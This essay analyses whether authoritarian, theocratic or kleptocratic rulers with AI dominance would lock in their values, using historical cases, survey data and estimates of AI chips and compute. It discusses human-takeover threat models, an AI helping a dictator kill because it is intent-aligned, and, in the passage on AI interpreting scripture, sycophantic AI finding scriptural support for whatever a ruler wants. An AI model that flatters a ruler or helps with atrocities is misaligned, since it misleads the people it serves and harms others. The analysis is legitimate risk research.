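In 1989 Khomeini also advised dropping the rule that the supreme leader must be one of the highest religious authorities. When he died that June, a clerical assembly chose Khamenei, who did not hold that rank, by 60 votes out of 74. But the amended constitution barred changes to some things, including the state's Islamic character and the principle of religious leadership. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, Iran tried to make permanent the authority to interpret Islam while loosening the limits on what that authority could decide.

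The political theorist Rasoul Namazi argues in *Ayatollah Khomeini* that this doctrine broke with Shia tradition and could open the way to modernising it. Some policies changed quickly. In 1989 the government began to promote contraception, and births fell from more than six per woman in the mid-1980s to about two by 2000. Khamenei turned against the programme in the 2010s.

However, a ruler who can override religious law when it gets in the state's way can also override the protections that law gives people. In the summer of 1988, Khomeini ordered the execution of political prisoners, and officials hanged thousands of them. Hossein-Ali Montazeri, his chosen successor, objected on religious grounds and lost his position.

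### Reversals in Riyadh and Rome

Saudi Arabia's leading cleric ruled in 1990 that women should not drive. King Salman lifted the ban in 2017, noting in his decree that most senior scholars saw no religious objection. Since 2016 the government has also taken away the religious police's power of arrest, reopened cinemas after 35 years and let adult women travel without a male guardian's permission. The share of Saudi women in the labour force roughly doubled within a few years.

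Saudi Arabia's basic law still names the Quran and the Prophet's example as its constitution. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman changed policy by changing which interpretations the state enforced, after detaining clerics and princes who might have opposed him. He also jailed women who had campaigned for the right to drive, weeks before the state granted it. The speed of these reforms is evidence against the view that religious regimes have rigid values, but it also shows how much depends on one man, who could reverse the reforms or make them permanent.

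The Catholic Church took much longer to change. In 1864 Pope Pius IX condemned the idea that everyone is free to choose the religion they think is true. In 1965 bishops at the Second Vatican Council voted 2,308 to 70 for a declaration that people have a right to religious freedom and that no government may force them to act against their conscience. Franco's Spain, which had restricted Protestant worship, passed a law on religious freedom two years later.

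The bishops presented the declaration as a development of older teaching and said that it did not change people's duty towards the true religion. Archbishop Marcel Lefebvre considered it a betrayal and led a traditionalist movement against it. Whichever side was right, describing a change as a deeper understanding of revelation lets believers revise a rule without admitting that the revelation was wrong.

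All three governments changed under pressure. Iran was fighting a long war with a damaged economy. Saudi Arabia needed jobs for a young population and income besides oil. The Church had lost most of its own territory, faced hostile communist governments in eastern Europe, and had many American bishops who valued their country's religious freedom. A pope with AI dominance in 1864 would have faced none of these pressures, and his successors might still enforce his views. These reversals show that religious rulers can revise their values, but are weaker evidence that such rulers would do so without pressure.

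### The Taliban since 2021

The Taliban are better evidence for religious lock-in because they have kept their rules despite the great damage this has done. When they first ruled Afghanistan, from 1996 to 2001, they closed girls' schools and barred women from most jobs. After they returned to power in August 2021, their spokesmen suggested they had changed. Within eighteen months, the Taliban had ended girls' schooling after the sixth grade, closed universities to women and barred women from working for most aid groups. A 2024 law forbade women to sing or read aloud in public.

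The country has lost aid, skilled workers and diplomatic recognition because of these policies, but the Taliban have not relented. They have also cut off the internet across large areas to "prevent immorality", according to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. Such shutdowns hinder AI development, but they suggest that the Taliban might use AI developed elsewhere to enforce their moral rules.

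Even here, scripture alone does not explain the policy. No other Muslim-majority country bans girls from secondary school, and the head of al-Azhar, one of the most respected institutions in Sunni Islam, said that closing universities to women contradicted Islamic law. Some senior Taliban also opposed the ban. In March 2022 the education ministry reopened girls' secondary schools, then closed them within hours on orders from the leadership. The movement's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, rules by decree, and his colleagues have been unable to overrule him. If they had been able to, the movement might have let girls return to school without changing its beliefs.

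### Iran in late 2026

It has recently been unclear who makes the final decisions in Iran. On 28 February 2026 a US-Israeli strike killed Ali Khamenei, and his son Mojtaba became supreme leader about a week later. *Tehran Games* (Azizi, 2026) reports that Mojtaba had still not appeared in public by early December and that he communicates in writing or through deputies. In July, *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026) reported that he had not even sent a message to his father's main funeral ceremonies. That month, *Iran’s New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (Asharq Al-Awsat, 2026) described a group of military, clerical and civilian figures making decisions together.

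Mojtaba seems to have gained control since then. *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026) reports that he promoted a new group of hardline commanders in August. He also chose Mohsen Rezaei, who led the Revolutionary Guards in the 1980s, to run the national security council. Azizi interprets this as Mojtaba consolidating power.

The new leader's messages have continued his father's confrontational ideology, according to Space War's *Mojtaba Khamenei*. But the conditions Azizi lists from Rezaei's terms for reopening the Strait of Hormuz concern regional fighting, frozen assets and an American naval blockade, not religious law. Iran's rulers have been more willing to bend their rules on contracts and contraception than to abandon their hostility to America and Israel. If they used AI to fix their values, those values might therefore come as much from the Revolutionary Guards' interests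 as from the Quran.

### If an AI interpreted scripture

Iranians already receive written rulings from a leader they never see, so an AI could take over issuing them with little visible change. If the government trained an AI to settle religious questions, its trainers would have to choose which commentators it followed, because the Quran alone does not establish whether jurists should govern.

If the trainers modelled the AI on Khomeini, they would also have to choose which period of his views to use. An AI based on his early views would accept a constitutional monarchy. One based on his 1970 lectures would require rule by jurists, and one based on his letter of January 1988 would let the state suspend the hajj. Whichever they chose, the AI could enforce it for centuries as the plain meaning of revelation. The trainers would have made the most important interpretive decisions, possibly without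 noticing.

A supreme leader might prefer an AI that obeys whoever holds his office, because an AI bound to a fixed interpretation of religious law could refuse his orders. Khomeini's letter shows how strongly one religious ruler objected to such limits. This weakens the third step of the argument for religious lock-in, since a ruler like Khomeini might make his office permanent but leave the law open to revision.

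Doctrine could also make it harder for a religious regime to fix its values for good. Most Shia jurists say that believers should follow a living scholar, which would rule out permanent obedience to an AI copy of a dead one. Iran's constitution also describes rule by a jurist as an arrangement for the period before the hidden imam returns. But Khomeini set aside a much older tradition when he claimed power for jurists, so a later leader could probably set these obstacles aside too. He could also sign rulings that an AI drafted for him.

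Much would depend on whether the AI was honest with the ruler. AI systems often learn to tell people what they want to hear, and one that did this could find scriptural support for anything he wished. An honest AI might raise doubts that his advisers were afraid to mention. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that some fanatics might agree to an impartial inquiry because they believe more knowledge can only prove them right. It also discusses the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's hope that any group careful enough to build an aligned superintelligence would be humble enough to let it improve on their values. The essay replies that fanatics could steal the technology without acquiring the humility, and a government like the Taliban's seems more likely to steal it than to build it.

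### Infallible doctrines without a god

Secular rulers have claimed similar certainty. Hitler's deputy Rudolf Hess declared that "the Führer is always right", and Lenin wrote in 1913 that Marxist doctrine "is omnipotent because it is true". After Mao died, Hua Guofeng's supporters promised to uphold whatever policies Mao had made and follow whatever instructions he had given. This was about as clear an attempt to make a doctrine permanent as any theocracy has made.

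Deng Xiaoping's allies defeated it by quoting another of Mao's slogans, "seek truth from facts". In 1981 the party formally concluded that Mao had made serious mistakes but that his achievements outweighed them. Like the Catholic bishops, they kept the source of authority and changed what it required. Even North Korea, probably the most closed secular regime, has abandoned one of its founder's central aims. In early 2024 Kim Jong Un renounced reunification with the South, and a monument to reunification disappeared from Pyongyang.

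Religious doctrines may be harder to disprove than secular ones. Communists promised abundance in this world, and Soviet leaders could see that capitalist countries were richer. Nobody can check a promise of paradise after death, so failure on Earth gives a religious ruler less reason to lose his faith. But religious rulers usually share their scripture with scholars they do not control. The dissident cleric Mohsen Kadivar can quote the Quran against Iran's government, and scholars at al-Azhar in Cairo can quote it against the Taliban, whereas nobody outside North Korea has comparable authority over Kim's doctrine.

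There are too few modern theocracies to settle this with statistics. Theocracies are probably more likely than kleptocracies or pragmatic party states to want a doctrine fixed forever, because those regimes care less about doctrine. But there is little evidence that theocracies are more likely to want this than secular regimes whose leaders consider themselves equally infallible.

### Would people create a hell?

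The damage from lock-in would depend on which values a regime fixed. A strict religious state could forbid most of what other people enjoy without wanting anyone to suffer. The worst possibility is a ruler who believes that wicked people deserve endless torment and uses AI to inflict it.

For *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, David Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how common such wishes are, and analysed the 1,084 who passed checks for attention, honesty and consistency. They asked whether people should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish all evil people with extreme suffering forever. The strictest measure counted only people who agreed, separately chose "forever" as how long the most evil people should suffer unbearable pain, and said that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved this.

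| Country | Religion and the state | Agreed that people should create hell | Also gave both other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No official religion | 18–20% | 11–14% |
| United Kingdom | Official church with little power over law | 18–20% | 11–14% |
| Pakistan | Islamic republic | 51% | About 11% |
| China | Officially atheist ruling party | 51–57% | 19–25% |
| Saudi Arabia | Monarchy under religious law | 51–57% | 19–25% |
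| Turkey | Secular constitution | 51–57% | 19–25% |

*Ranges cover all the countries in a group, because the essay does not give a separate figure for each.*

These results do not split neatly between religious and secular governments. On the strictest measure, Pakistan, an Islamic republic, is level with Britain and America, while China, where most people are atheist or agnostic, is level with Saudi Arabia. Pakistan's position is doubtful because only 13 per cent of its sample passed the checks. Some of the gap between countries may also come from translation or from differences in who uses each online platform, since the researchers recruited the British and American samples through one platform and the others through another.

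Differences between individuals are more informative. People who wanted to create hell were somewhat more likely to say that some sources of knowledge are always correct (a correlation of 0.32). This belief was slightly more strongly correlated with wanting society to enforce one's core beliefs on everyone (0.37), and slightly less strongly with sadism (0.25). Statements about devotion to one's own religion had correlations of 0.26 and 0.34. Dogmatism therefore seems to matter about as much as religious devotion.

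People who answer an abstract question in a few seconds may only mean that they strongly dislike evil. Some may also think of hell as a deterrent that nobody would have to suffer. Careless clicking probably explains only part of the result. If the question about duration offered ten answers, someone who chose at random would meet the strictest measure about 4 per cent of the time. People who tend to agree with everything or pick the last option would meet it more often.

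Religious teaching may also restrain believers. Christianity and Islam reserve final judgement for God, and Althaus and his co-authors know of no serious theologian who has proposed that humans build a hell. They worry more about a believer with unusual ideas who tries to make scripture come true, and about secular rulers who want endless punishment for traitors. They also point out that a powerful AI could make such a wish as easy to carry out as answering a survey.

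A survey of the public cannot show what rulers want, but it suggests why the number of rulers matters. Suppose that 20 per cent of a population sincerely wanted to create a hell. A ruler chosen at random would have a 20 per cent chance of wanting it, but the chance that a majority of a randomly chosen council of twelve would want it is only about 0.4 per cent. A leader who picked the council members for their zeal would remove most of that protection.

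## Which differences would remain if the ruler had superhuman AI?

Sultan Qaboos of Oman opened schools in the 1970s largely because he feared a revolution. The Taliban have kept girls out of secondary school since 2021, even though they have lost aid and diplomatic recognition over it. AI dominance would have removed Qaboos's main reason for opening schools, while the Taliban would still have their reason for the ban and would no longer be penalized for it.

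Some differences between regimes come from constraints on rulers, and others come from rulers' aims. A constraint is anything that makes a policy costly, risky or impossible, such as a politburo that can dismiss the leader or an economy that needs literate workers. An aim is what a ruler would pursue if nobody could punish or reward him. AI dominance would weaken most constraints without directly changing anyone's aims, so behaviour that resulted from constraints is a poor guide to what a dominant ruler would do.

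One commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, a LessWrong post by the researcher Tom Davidson, argues that Hitler protected his inner circle because he needed its cooperation, and that he might have killed more than 95 per cent of humanity if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with an AI. That goes well beyond anything Hitler is known to have planned. He admired the British Empire and allied himself with Japan, but we can't tell from the record whether he would have tolerated either once he no longer needed to.

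### Sorting the historical findings

| Historical finding | Constraint or aim? | Under AI dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Economies tend to do better when insiders can dismiss the autocrat | Constraint | Fades if the AI obeys the leader alone |
| Rulers who expect to stay have reason to tax businesses instead of looting them | Constraint | Fades once machines do the work |
| Oil-rich rulers share more when they fear a left-wing revolution | Constraint | Disappears |
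| Unchecked civilian rulers start the most disputes | Mostly constraint | Fades, because no dominant ruler need fear defeat |
| Some leaders use mass killing to break a rival's power | Constraint | Disappears along with the rivals |
| Revolutionary leaders with an exclusionary ideology start more mass killings | Mostly aim | Remains, and the killing becomes easier |
| Nazi planners meant to remove most Poles, while Soviet rulers let most obedient ones stay | Mostly aim | Remains |
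| Some religious rulers enforce doctrine at great cost to their countries | Aim, though others have bent under pressure | Remains, and the cost falls |
| Developmental autocracies pursue growth pragmatically | Unclear | Unclear |

Some constraints made rulers more cruel, such as Sultan Said's fear of educated subjects and other leaders' fear of rivals. Losing these fears would make a ruler freer to be kind as well as to do harm.

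If the AI obeyed a party committee, its members could still outvote their leader. But they would no longer need to worry about growth, revolt or foreign armies, so they would decide most questions by their own aims.

Constraints can also change aims over time. *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, gives the example of Mormon polygamy. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. The essay concludes that today's moral agreement partly reflects pressure to conform and might not last without it. But the Mormons' disapproval now seems sincere, so officials who have spent their careers raising living standards might likewise come to value doing so for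 its own sake.

### What killing reveals about aims

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that terminal values matter more as technology advances. This argument applies most strongly at "technological maturity", when a civilisation has tremendous control over the world around it. Most people now die of causes that nobody intends, such as disease and ageing. Technology has greatly reduced deaths from infection and hunger since 1800. If this continues, a growing share of the remaining harm will be harm that somebody chose.

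This is why the essay leaves accidental famines out of its death tolls. It compares intentional and accidental deaths to murder and manslaughter, which the law treats differently partly because a murderer's intent helps predict what he will do next. Mao's famine began with bad theories of farming, which a competent AI could have corrected. An AI could also have told Hitler that his beliefs about Jews were false, but he would probably have ignored it, and an intent-aligned AI would still have helped him kill them.

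However, this argument understates the danger of negligent rulers. China kept exporting grain during the famine, which suggests that Mao gave peasants' lives little weight compared with his other goals. AI could have prevented the food shortage without making him care more about them. His indifference would do less damage if feeding everyone cost almost nothing, but it would still matter whenever people were in the way of something he wanted.

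Intentional killing can also be a means to something else. The essay's list of the ten worst atrocities since 1800 includes the First World War, which it attributes mainly to competition between states. A state with AI dominance would have no competitors. Killing that damaged a ruler's other goals is therefore useful evidence of his terminal values.

In November 1943, for example, German forces shot about 42,000 Jewish forced laborers in the Lublin district of occupied Poland, although Germany badly needed workers. The motives were mixed, because recent revolts in the camps had alarmed Himmler. But the Nazis killed useful workers in many other places too, which is hard to explain unless they wanted extermination for its own sake.

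### Pragmatism without a clear purpose

Economic growth is much weaker evidence of a ruler's aims, because wealth is useful for almost anything. Forethought similarly argues that people with very different values agree on the importance of health and wealth partly because both help them get other things. They may stop agreeing once they have plenty of both and turn to what they want for its own sake.

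Suppose three ruling parties built ports and technical colleges in 1990. One wanted its citizens to live well, another wanted a powerful nation, and the third only wanted to stay in office. Their records might be almost identical. If AI did all the work, the party that cared about its citizens could give them long and comfortable lives. The nationalist party might use the same resources for weapons and space colonies. The party that only wanted to stay in office would have no particular reason to use them for anyone's benefit.

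*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* is fairly reassuring about China. It describes the government as a pragmatic technocracy that abandoned Mao's fanaticism long ago. Its guess is that between 5 and 25 per cent of Communist Party members are true believers and that most of the rest are careerists. As evidence it cites a 2023 Pew Research Center analysis, which found that 40 per cent of members believed in feng shui, a traditional practice hard to reconcile with Marxist materialism.

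Careerists are less dangerous than fanatics, but they mostly do what their superiors reward. Their lack of conviction would protect nobody if the AI obeyed only Xi Jinping, who often urges Communist Party members to keep their faith in Marxism.

The party's treatment of people who bring in little revenue is better evidence, but it is mixed. The government says it spent nearly 1.6 trillion yuan on ending extreme poverty between 2013 and 2020, much of it in remote villages that contributed little to the economy. The campaign also gave the party a success to advertise. Meanwhile, the basic pension for elderly villagers has remained a small fraction of what retired city workers receive.

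China's record since 1978 is fairly strong evidence that its leaders do not share Pol Pot's aims, because they have had many opportunities to act on such aims and have acted very differently. It is weaker evidence that they would look after Chinese citizens they no longer needed, and weaker still that they would look after foreigners.

### When has a ruler had enough?

Wintrobe's *The Tinpot and the Totalitarian* (1990) models two extreme kinds of dictator. A "tin-pot" dictator wants palaces, Mercedes-Benzes and Swiss bank accounts, and spends as little as possible on staying in power. A "totalitarian" dictator wants as much power over the population as he can get. When the economy declines, the tin-pot represses people more, while the totalitarian represses them less.

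Growth has the opposite effect on totalitarian regimes. According to *Purge to succeed*, a Times Higher Education review of Wintrobe's later book, it increases people's loyalty, which lets the regime gain more power by repressing them more. On this model, AI-driven abundance could lead a tin-pot to repress less and a totalitarian to repress more. This stretches the model a long way, since a ruler with machine police would hardly need loyalty. Real dictators also have mixed motives. The book treats them as pursuing a weighted average of power and personal consumption, with the two pure types at the extremes, according to The Independent Review (1999).

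A tin-pot's aims are satiable if he eventually has so much that more is worth very little to him. An insatiable aim can absorb any amount of resources. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* suggests that most people with selfish aims would be happy with a galaxy or two, whereas someone who wants to reshape the universe according to a doctrine would always want more.

Suppose a kleptocrat has $10 billion a year to spend as he likes. He spends $9.9 billion on himself and $100 million on other people. AI dominance then gives him $10,000 trillion a year, nearly a hundred times what the whole world produces today. If only his selfish wishes are satiable, he might try to maximise

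a × ln(x) + b × y

where x is what he spends on himself, y is what he spends on others, and a and b are fixed numbers that reflect how much he cares about each. The logarithm, ln(x), rises more and more slowly as x grows. An extra dollar for himself is worth a/x to him and an extra dollar for others is always worth b, so he stops spending on himself when x = a/b. That was $9.9 billion before, and it stays at $9.9 billion however rich he becomes. The table compares this with what happens if his concern for others is satiable too, or if only that concern is.

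| Which of his wishes are satiable? | Spent on himself each year | Spent on others each year | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the selfish ones | $9.9 billion | Nearly $10,000 trillion | About $1.2 million |
| Both, at the same rate | $9,900 trillion | $100 trillion | About $12,000 |
| Only his concern for others | Nearly $10,000 trillion | $100 million | About 1 cent |

Before he had AI, he would have behaved the same way in all three cases, so his record as an ordinary kleptocrat is almost no help in predicting whether the rest of humanity would become rich or starve.

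Billionaires provide some evidence about how generosity changes with wealth. Forethought estimates that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of the roughly $800 billion they could earn annually from their combined fortunes. It also finds little correlation between wealth and the share people give. This looks most like the middle case in the table, where others receive a small but fairly constant share. But some billionaires plan to give much more later, and most are unlike rulers such as Mobutu.

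### Status, fear and forbidden lives

A kleptocrat may have desires that money cannot satisfy. Mobutu had the television news open with an image of himself descending from the clouds. Forethought imagines rulers who collect galaxies, build ever more shrines to themselves or want larger works of art than a rival has. The desire to outdo a rival might fade under AI dominance, since nobody could compete, but a ruler might still want to outdo every ruler before him.

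Commenters on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* disagree about where such desires would lead. One argues that people never feel they have enough, because luxuries such as air conditioning come to seem like necessities. Another thinks that beyond their physical needs, people mostly want things from each other, such as love or "everyone cowering in fear". A ruler who wanted to be feared would have a reason to keep people alive but not to let them feel safe. The first commenter replies that the ruler might find AI companions more satisfying and have no use for people.

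Distance from the ruler might limit the harm. One commenter on *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that power-hungry people seldom care what happens in other galaxies, so conditions would be worst near the dictator and quite good in most of the universe. Someone replies that most people have views about how everyone should live, and that a pure power-seeker would use all the matter he could reach to prolong his own life. On Earth, distance would offer little protection from a ruler whose machines could watch everyone.

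A doctrine can leave little room for other people even if its ruler, like Pol Pot, amasses no fortune. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* calls preferences "fussy" if they rule out most ways the world could be. Some religious fundamentalists, for example, condemn divorce, music and most books. Suppose a doctrine forbids ten things, each found in half of the lives people would otherwise choose. If the ten are independent, only one life in 1,024 would be acceptable without changes.

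Many people could give up what a doctrine forbids and still live well, as members of strict religious communities do now. People whom the doctrine condemns for their ancestry do not have that option. The essay points out that someone who values pleasure and someone who values wisdom could share a society that offers both, but no arrangement could satisfy both Nazis and Jews.

### Would a secure ruler still be cruel?

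Much of dictators' cruelty helps them gain or keep power. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a revised version of his post, Davidson argues that someone who already ruled the world and had abundant resources would have less reason to mistreat people. Such a ruler might therefore behave better once he was secure. Kim Jong Un had his uncle executed in 2013, and the United States holds his government responsible for the murder of his half-brother in 2017. Both men were potential rivals, and a ruler with AI dominance would not have needed to fear either. But he might be especially ruthless while still acquiring that dominance.

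Davidson nonetheless leans towards thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover, partly because humans can be sadistic or vengeful. He also expects the people most willing to seize the world to be unusually narcissistic, manipulative and callous. How strongly these concerns apply should depend on how a regime chooses its leaders. Coups and revolutions favour people prepared to kill. A party that promotes administrators over several decades may favour patience and caution, although Stalin also rose by being good at party administration.

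Unchecked power may also bring out cruelty in people who never had to fight for it. Saddam Hussein's elder son, Uday, ran Iraqi football, and former players said he had them jailed and beaten after defeats. He owed his position to his father, so a ruthless struggle for power cannot explain why such a man held it, and the beatings did not make the regime any safer.

Some cruelty is intrinsic, meaning that people want the suffering for its own sake. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that torture in the Nazi camps, the Soviet Gulag and the Khmer Rouge's prisons often went beyond what was needed to extract information or frighten opponents, and infers that the torturers also wanted to punish people they thought deserved to suffer. This is hard to confirm, because a paranoid regime may believe that more torture will uncover more spies. An AI that could reliably identify plotters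 would remove that reason for torture, but not the belief that traitors deserve it.

The essay also describes "purity spirals", in which followers prove their zeal by demanding harsher punishments for more people. A movement caught in such a spiral could keep finding enemies after it had defeated its real ones. A ruler who relied on machines would have less need to encourage this competition, but he might share his followers' beliefs. Security would therefore probably reduce cruelty most under kleptocrats and juntas that torture people mainly to stay in power, and least under rulers who think their victims deserve it.

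## Which authoritarian states could lead in AI?

The rulers who would do the most harm with AI dominance would first have to build frontier AI (the most capable systems at a given time), copy it, or take over a country that already has it. Few autocracies are close to doing any of these.

### What frontier AI requires

Companies train frontier models on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and need many more to serve their users. Researchers measure this capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a leading chip of 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. Chips from Nvidia, an American company, provide over 60 per cent of this capacity, and a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A government that loses access to both companies has few other suppliers.

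Data centres also need a lot of electricity soon. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, estimated that a one-year delay would cost a typical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States more than $500 million over its lifetime. Speed matters more than the price of power, so governments that can approve power lines without much debate have an advantage.

The other requirements are money, researchers and security. Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. A finished model is a file of numbers, known as weights, that can be copied, so its owner must be able to prevent theft.

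Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimated in October 2026 that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 was in the United States and about 10 per cent was in China. All other countries, democratic or not, shared the remaining 18 per cent.

### How far behind is China?

China is the only autocracy whose companies build models near the frontier. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen. In May 2026 CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June 2026, was about as capable as an American model from December 2025.

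Other estimates from 2026 vary widely. After the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, although the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the leading American models at hacking. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a performance gap of around 3 per cent, the lowest on record. Two months later the gap looked much larger. The Chinese entrepreneur 祁 (2026) reports in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") that the testing company Artificial Analysis gave the best American model 65 points and the best Chinese model, in twelfth place, 47. The same Chinese model had ranked fourth until Artificial Analysis changed its tests in late October.

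The choice of tests probably explains much of this disagreement. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 solved 98.6 per cent of the problems from a school mathematics contest, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved all of them. On an unpublished test of translating software into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Easy tests hide differences between strong models, and developers can train on published questions, deliberately or not. Artificial Analysis added harder tasks and more unpublished questions in October, so the larger gap it found probably better reflects what these models can do. CAISI and China Daily both belong to governments with an interest in the answer.

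Qi suspects that the United States is pulling ahead partly because American companies now use AI to help build better AI. If so, a seven-month gap matters more than it used to, because AI now improves more each month.

### China's chips, money and aims

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it has persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to restrict sales of the machines that make them. Epoch AI estimated in September that Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, would produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, its output could fall to about 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028. Fast memory is the main constraint on Huawei's output for now, but Epoch calculates that even if the company smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of it in 2028, it would reach only about 11 per cent of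 Nvidia's output.

According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia held the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in November 2026. That was 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

Smugglers have supplied a large share of China's AI computing power. Epoch estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate, 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total, though nobody outside China knows that total precisely.

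American policy could also quickly change how much computing power China has. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* warned that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. By mid-2026 the American government had lifted its ban on selling H200s, but China's government was turning them down to build up its own chip industry.

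Chinese companies also have much less money. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). State funding closes only part of that gap. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

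China has advantages that comparisons of models leave out. The Next Web's article says China installs industrial robots at nine times the American rate and leads in energy infrastructure. Gul (2026) argues in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that China also has dozens of strong developers, while the United States has three. If countries turned AI into power mainly by automating factories, China could do better than its models suggest.

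Chinese leaders have mostly described their aims in economic terms. A 2017 government plan set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and another from August 2025 called for more than 90 per cent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by the same year. Xi Jinping has stressed self-reliance in chips and software, which fits the decision to turn down H200s. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) noted in September that the government has also expressed concern about AI's risks. None of this suggests a plan to override every other state, but a government with such a plan would have good reason to keep quiet about it, and one without it might adopt one once it had the means.

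### The Gulf monarchies

The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have money, energy and governments that can build quickly. The Carnegie Endowment's model ranked the Emirates alongside the United States as the most competitive places for data centres. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* lists plans, announced by 2026, for 5 gigawatts of capacity in the Emirates and 3.5 gigawatts in Saudi Arabia. The planned Emirati data centres would use roughly thirty times as much power as Huawei's Inner Mongolian site did in November 2026.

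These are announcements, however, and most of the capacity depends on American chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, but it can refuse the next licence. American companies such as OpenAI and Oracle are also partners in the largest Emirati project and will use much of its capacity.

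A Gulf ruler could seize the data centres on his territory. He would then have many chips but no replacements, and would still need a frontier model and people to improve it. Abu Dhabi's own Falcon models, which first appeared in 2023, have not kept up with the frontier. The region is also exposed to war. In April 2026 Epoch judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

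The Gulf monarchies could become very important to AI without controlling it. Their best chance of AI dominance would probably be to share in an American lead, on terms the US government sets.

### Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russia lacks chips, capital and, increasingly, people. Sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine cut it off from Nvidia and from TSMC, which had manufactured Russia's own processors, and Russian chip factories are many years behind. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* puts the Russian economy at about $2 trillion a year, and the world now spends about half that much on AI equipment annually. Russia is also spending money on the war that it could otherwise spend on AI.

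Many of Russia's engineers have left since 2022. The internet company Yandex, once the country's best hope in AI, split in two in 2024. Russian investors bought its Russian business, and the rest became Nebius, which is based in Amsterdam and now rents AI computing power to American companies. Russia still has cheap energy and good mathematicians. It also has about 5,600 nuclear warheads, which could make it much harder for anyone else to achieve AI dominance.

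*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts only three authoritarian states as clearly governed by fanatical ideologies: Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan. Together they have about 2 per cent of the world's people. Their combined GDP is around $550 billion a year, which is about 0.5 per cent of the world's total and a little over half of what the world now spends on AI equipment.

Iran accounts for most of that sum and has good universities, but it has suffered years of sanctions and power cuts and, since February 2026, a war. North Korea's economy produces about $30 billion a year, by the essay's figure. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia cost an estimated $6.4 billion, more than a fifth of that. Afghanistan under the Taliban has almost no AI industry. The essay concludes that the most fanatical regimes seem to have almost no chance of catching up.

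Its count depends on how it separates fanatical regimes from others. It places China and Russia in a larger group with "concerning ideological tendencies", and counting either as fanatical would greatly change the 0.5 per cent figure.

### Can extremists build advanced technology?

The Khmer Rouge are the best evidence that extremism destroys technical capacity. They closed schools and universities and treated education as a sign of disloyalty, so teachers and engineers pretended to be peasants. By a common estimate, fewer than fifty of the country's roughly five hundred doctors remained in 1979; the rest had died or fled. The leaders were educated themselves, and Pol Pot had studied radio electronics in Paris, but a government that killed people for knowing foreign languages could not have built a semiconductor industry, let alone frontier AI.

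Nazi Germany and Stalin's Soviet Union were also murderous, but they produced some of the most advanced weapons of their time. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* attributes this partly to "pragmatic compartmentalization", in which fanatical rulers allow honest, non-ideological thinking in the fields that give them power. In March 1944, for instance, the Gestapo arrested Wernher von Braun, the engineer behind the V-2 rocket, for defeatist talk. His superiors got him released within weeks because the rocket programme needed him.

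Stalin's government banned the teaching of modern genetics in 1948, calling it bourgeois. The next year, officials planned a conference to purge physics of relativity and quantum mechanics in the same way, but cancelled it, reportedly because the scientists building the atomic bomb said they needed both theories. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb that August.

Compartmentalisation did not make these regimes equal to their rivals. Soviet scientists had detailed information from spies, and their first bomb was largely a copy of an American one. Germany drove out many of its best physicists because they were Jewish, and some later worked on the American bomb. The essay attributes the failure of Germany's nuclear programme partly to Nazi hostility towards "Jewish physics", although the German army had also concluded in 1942 that a bomb would take too long to affect the war.

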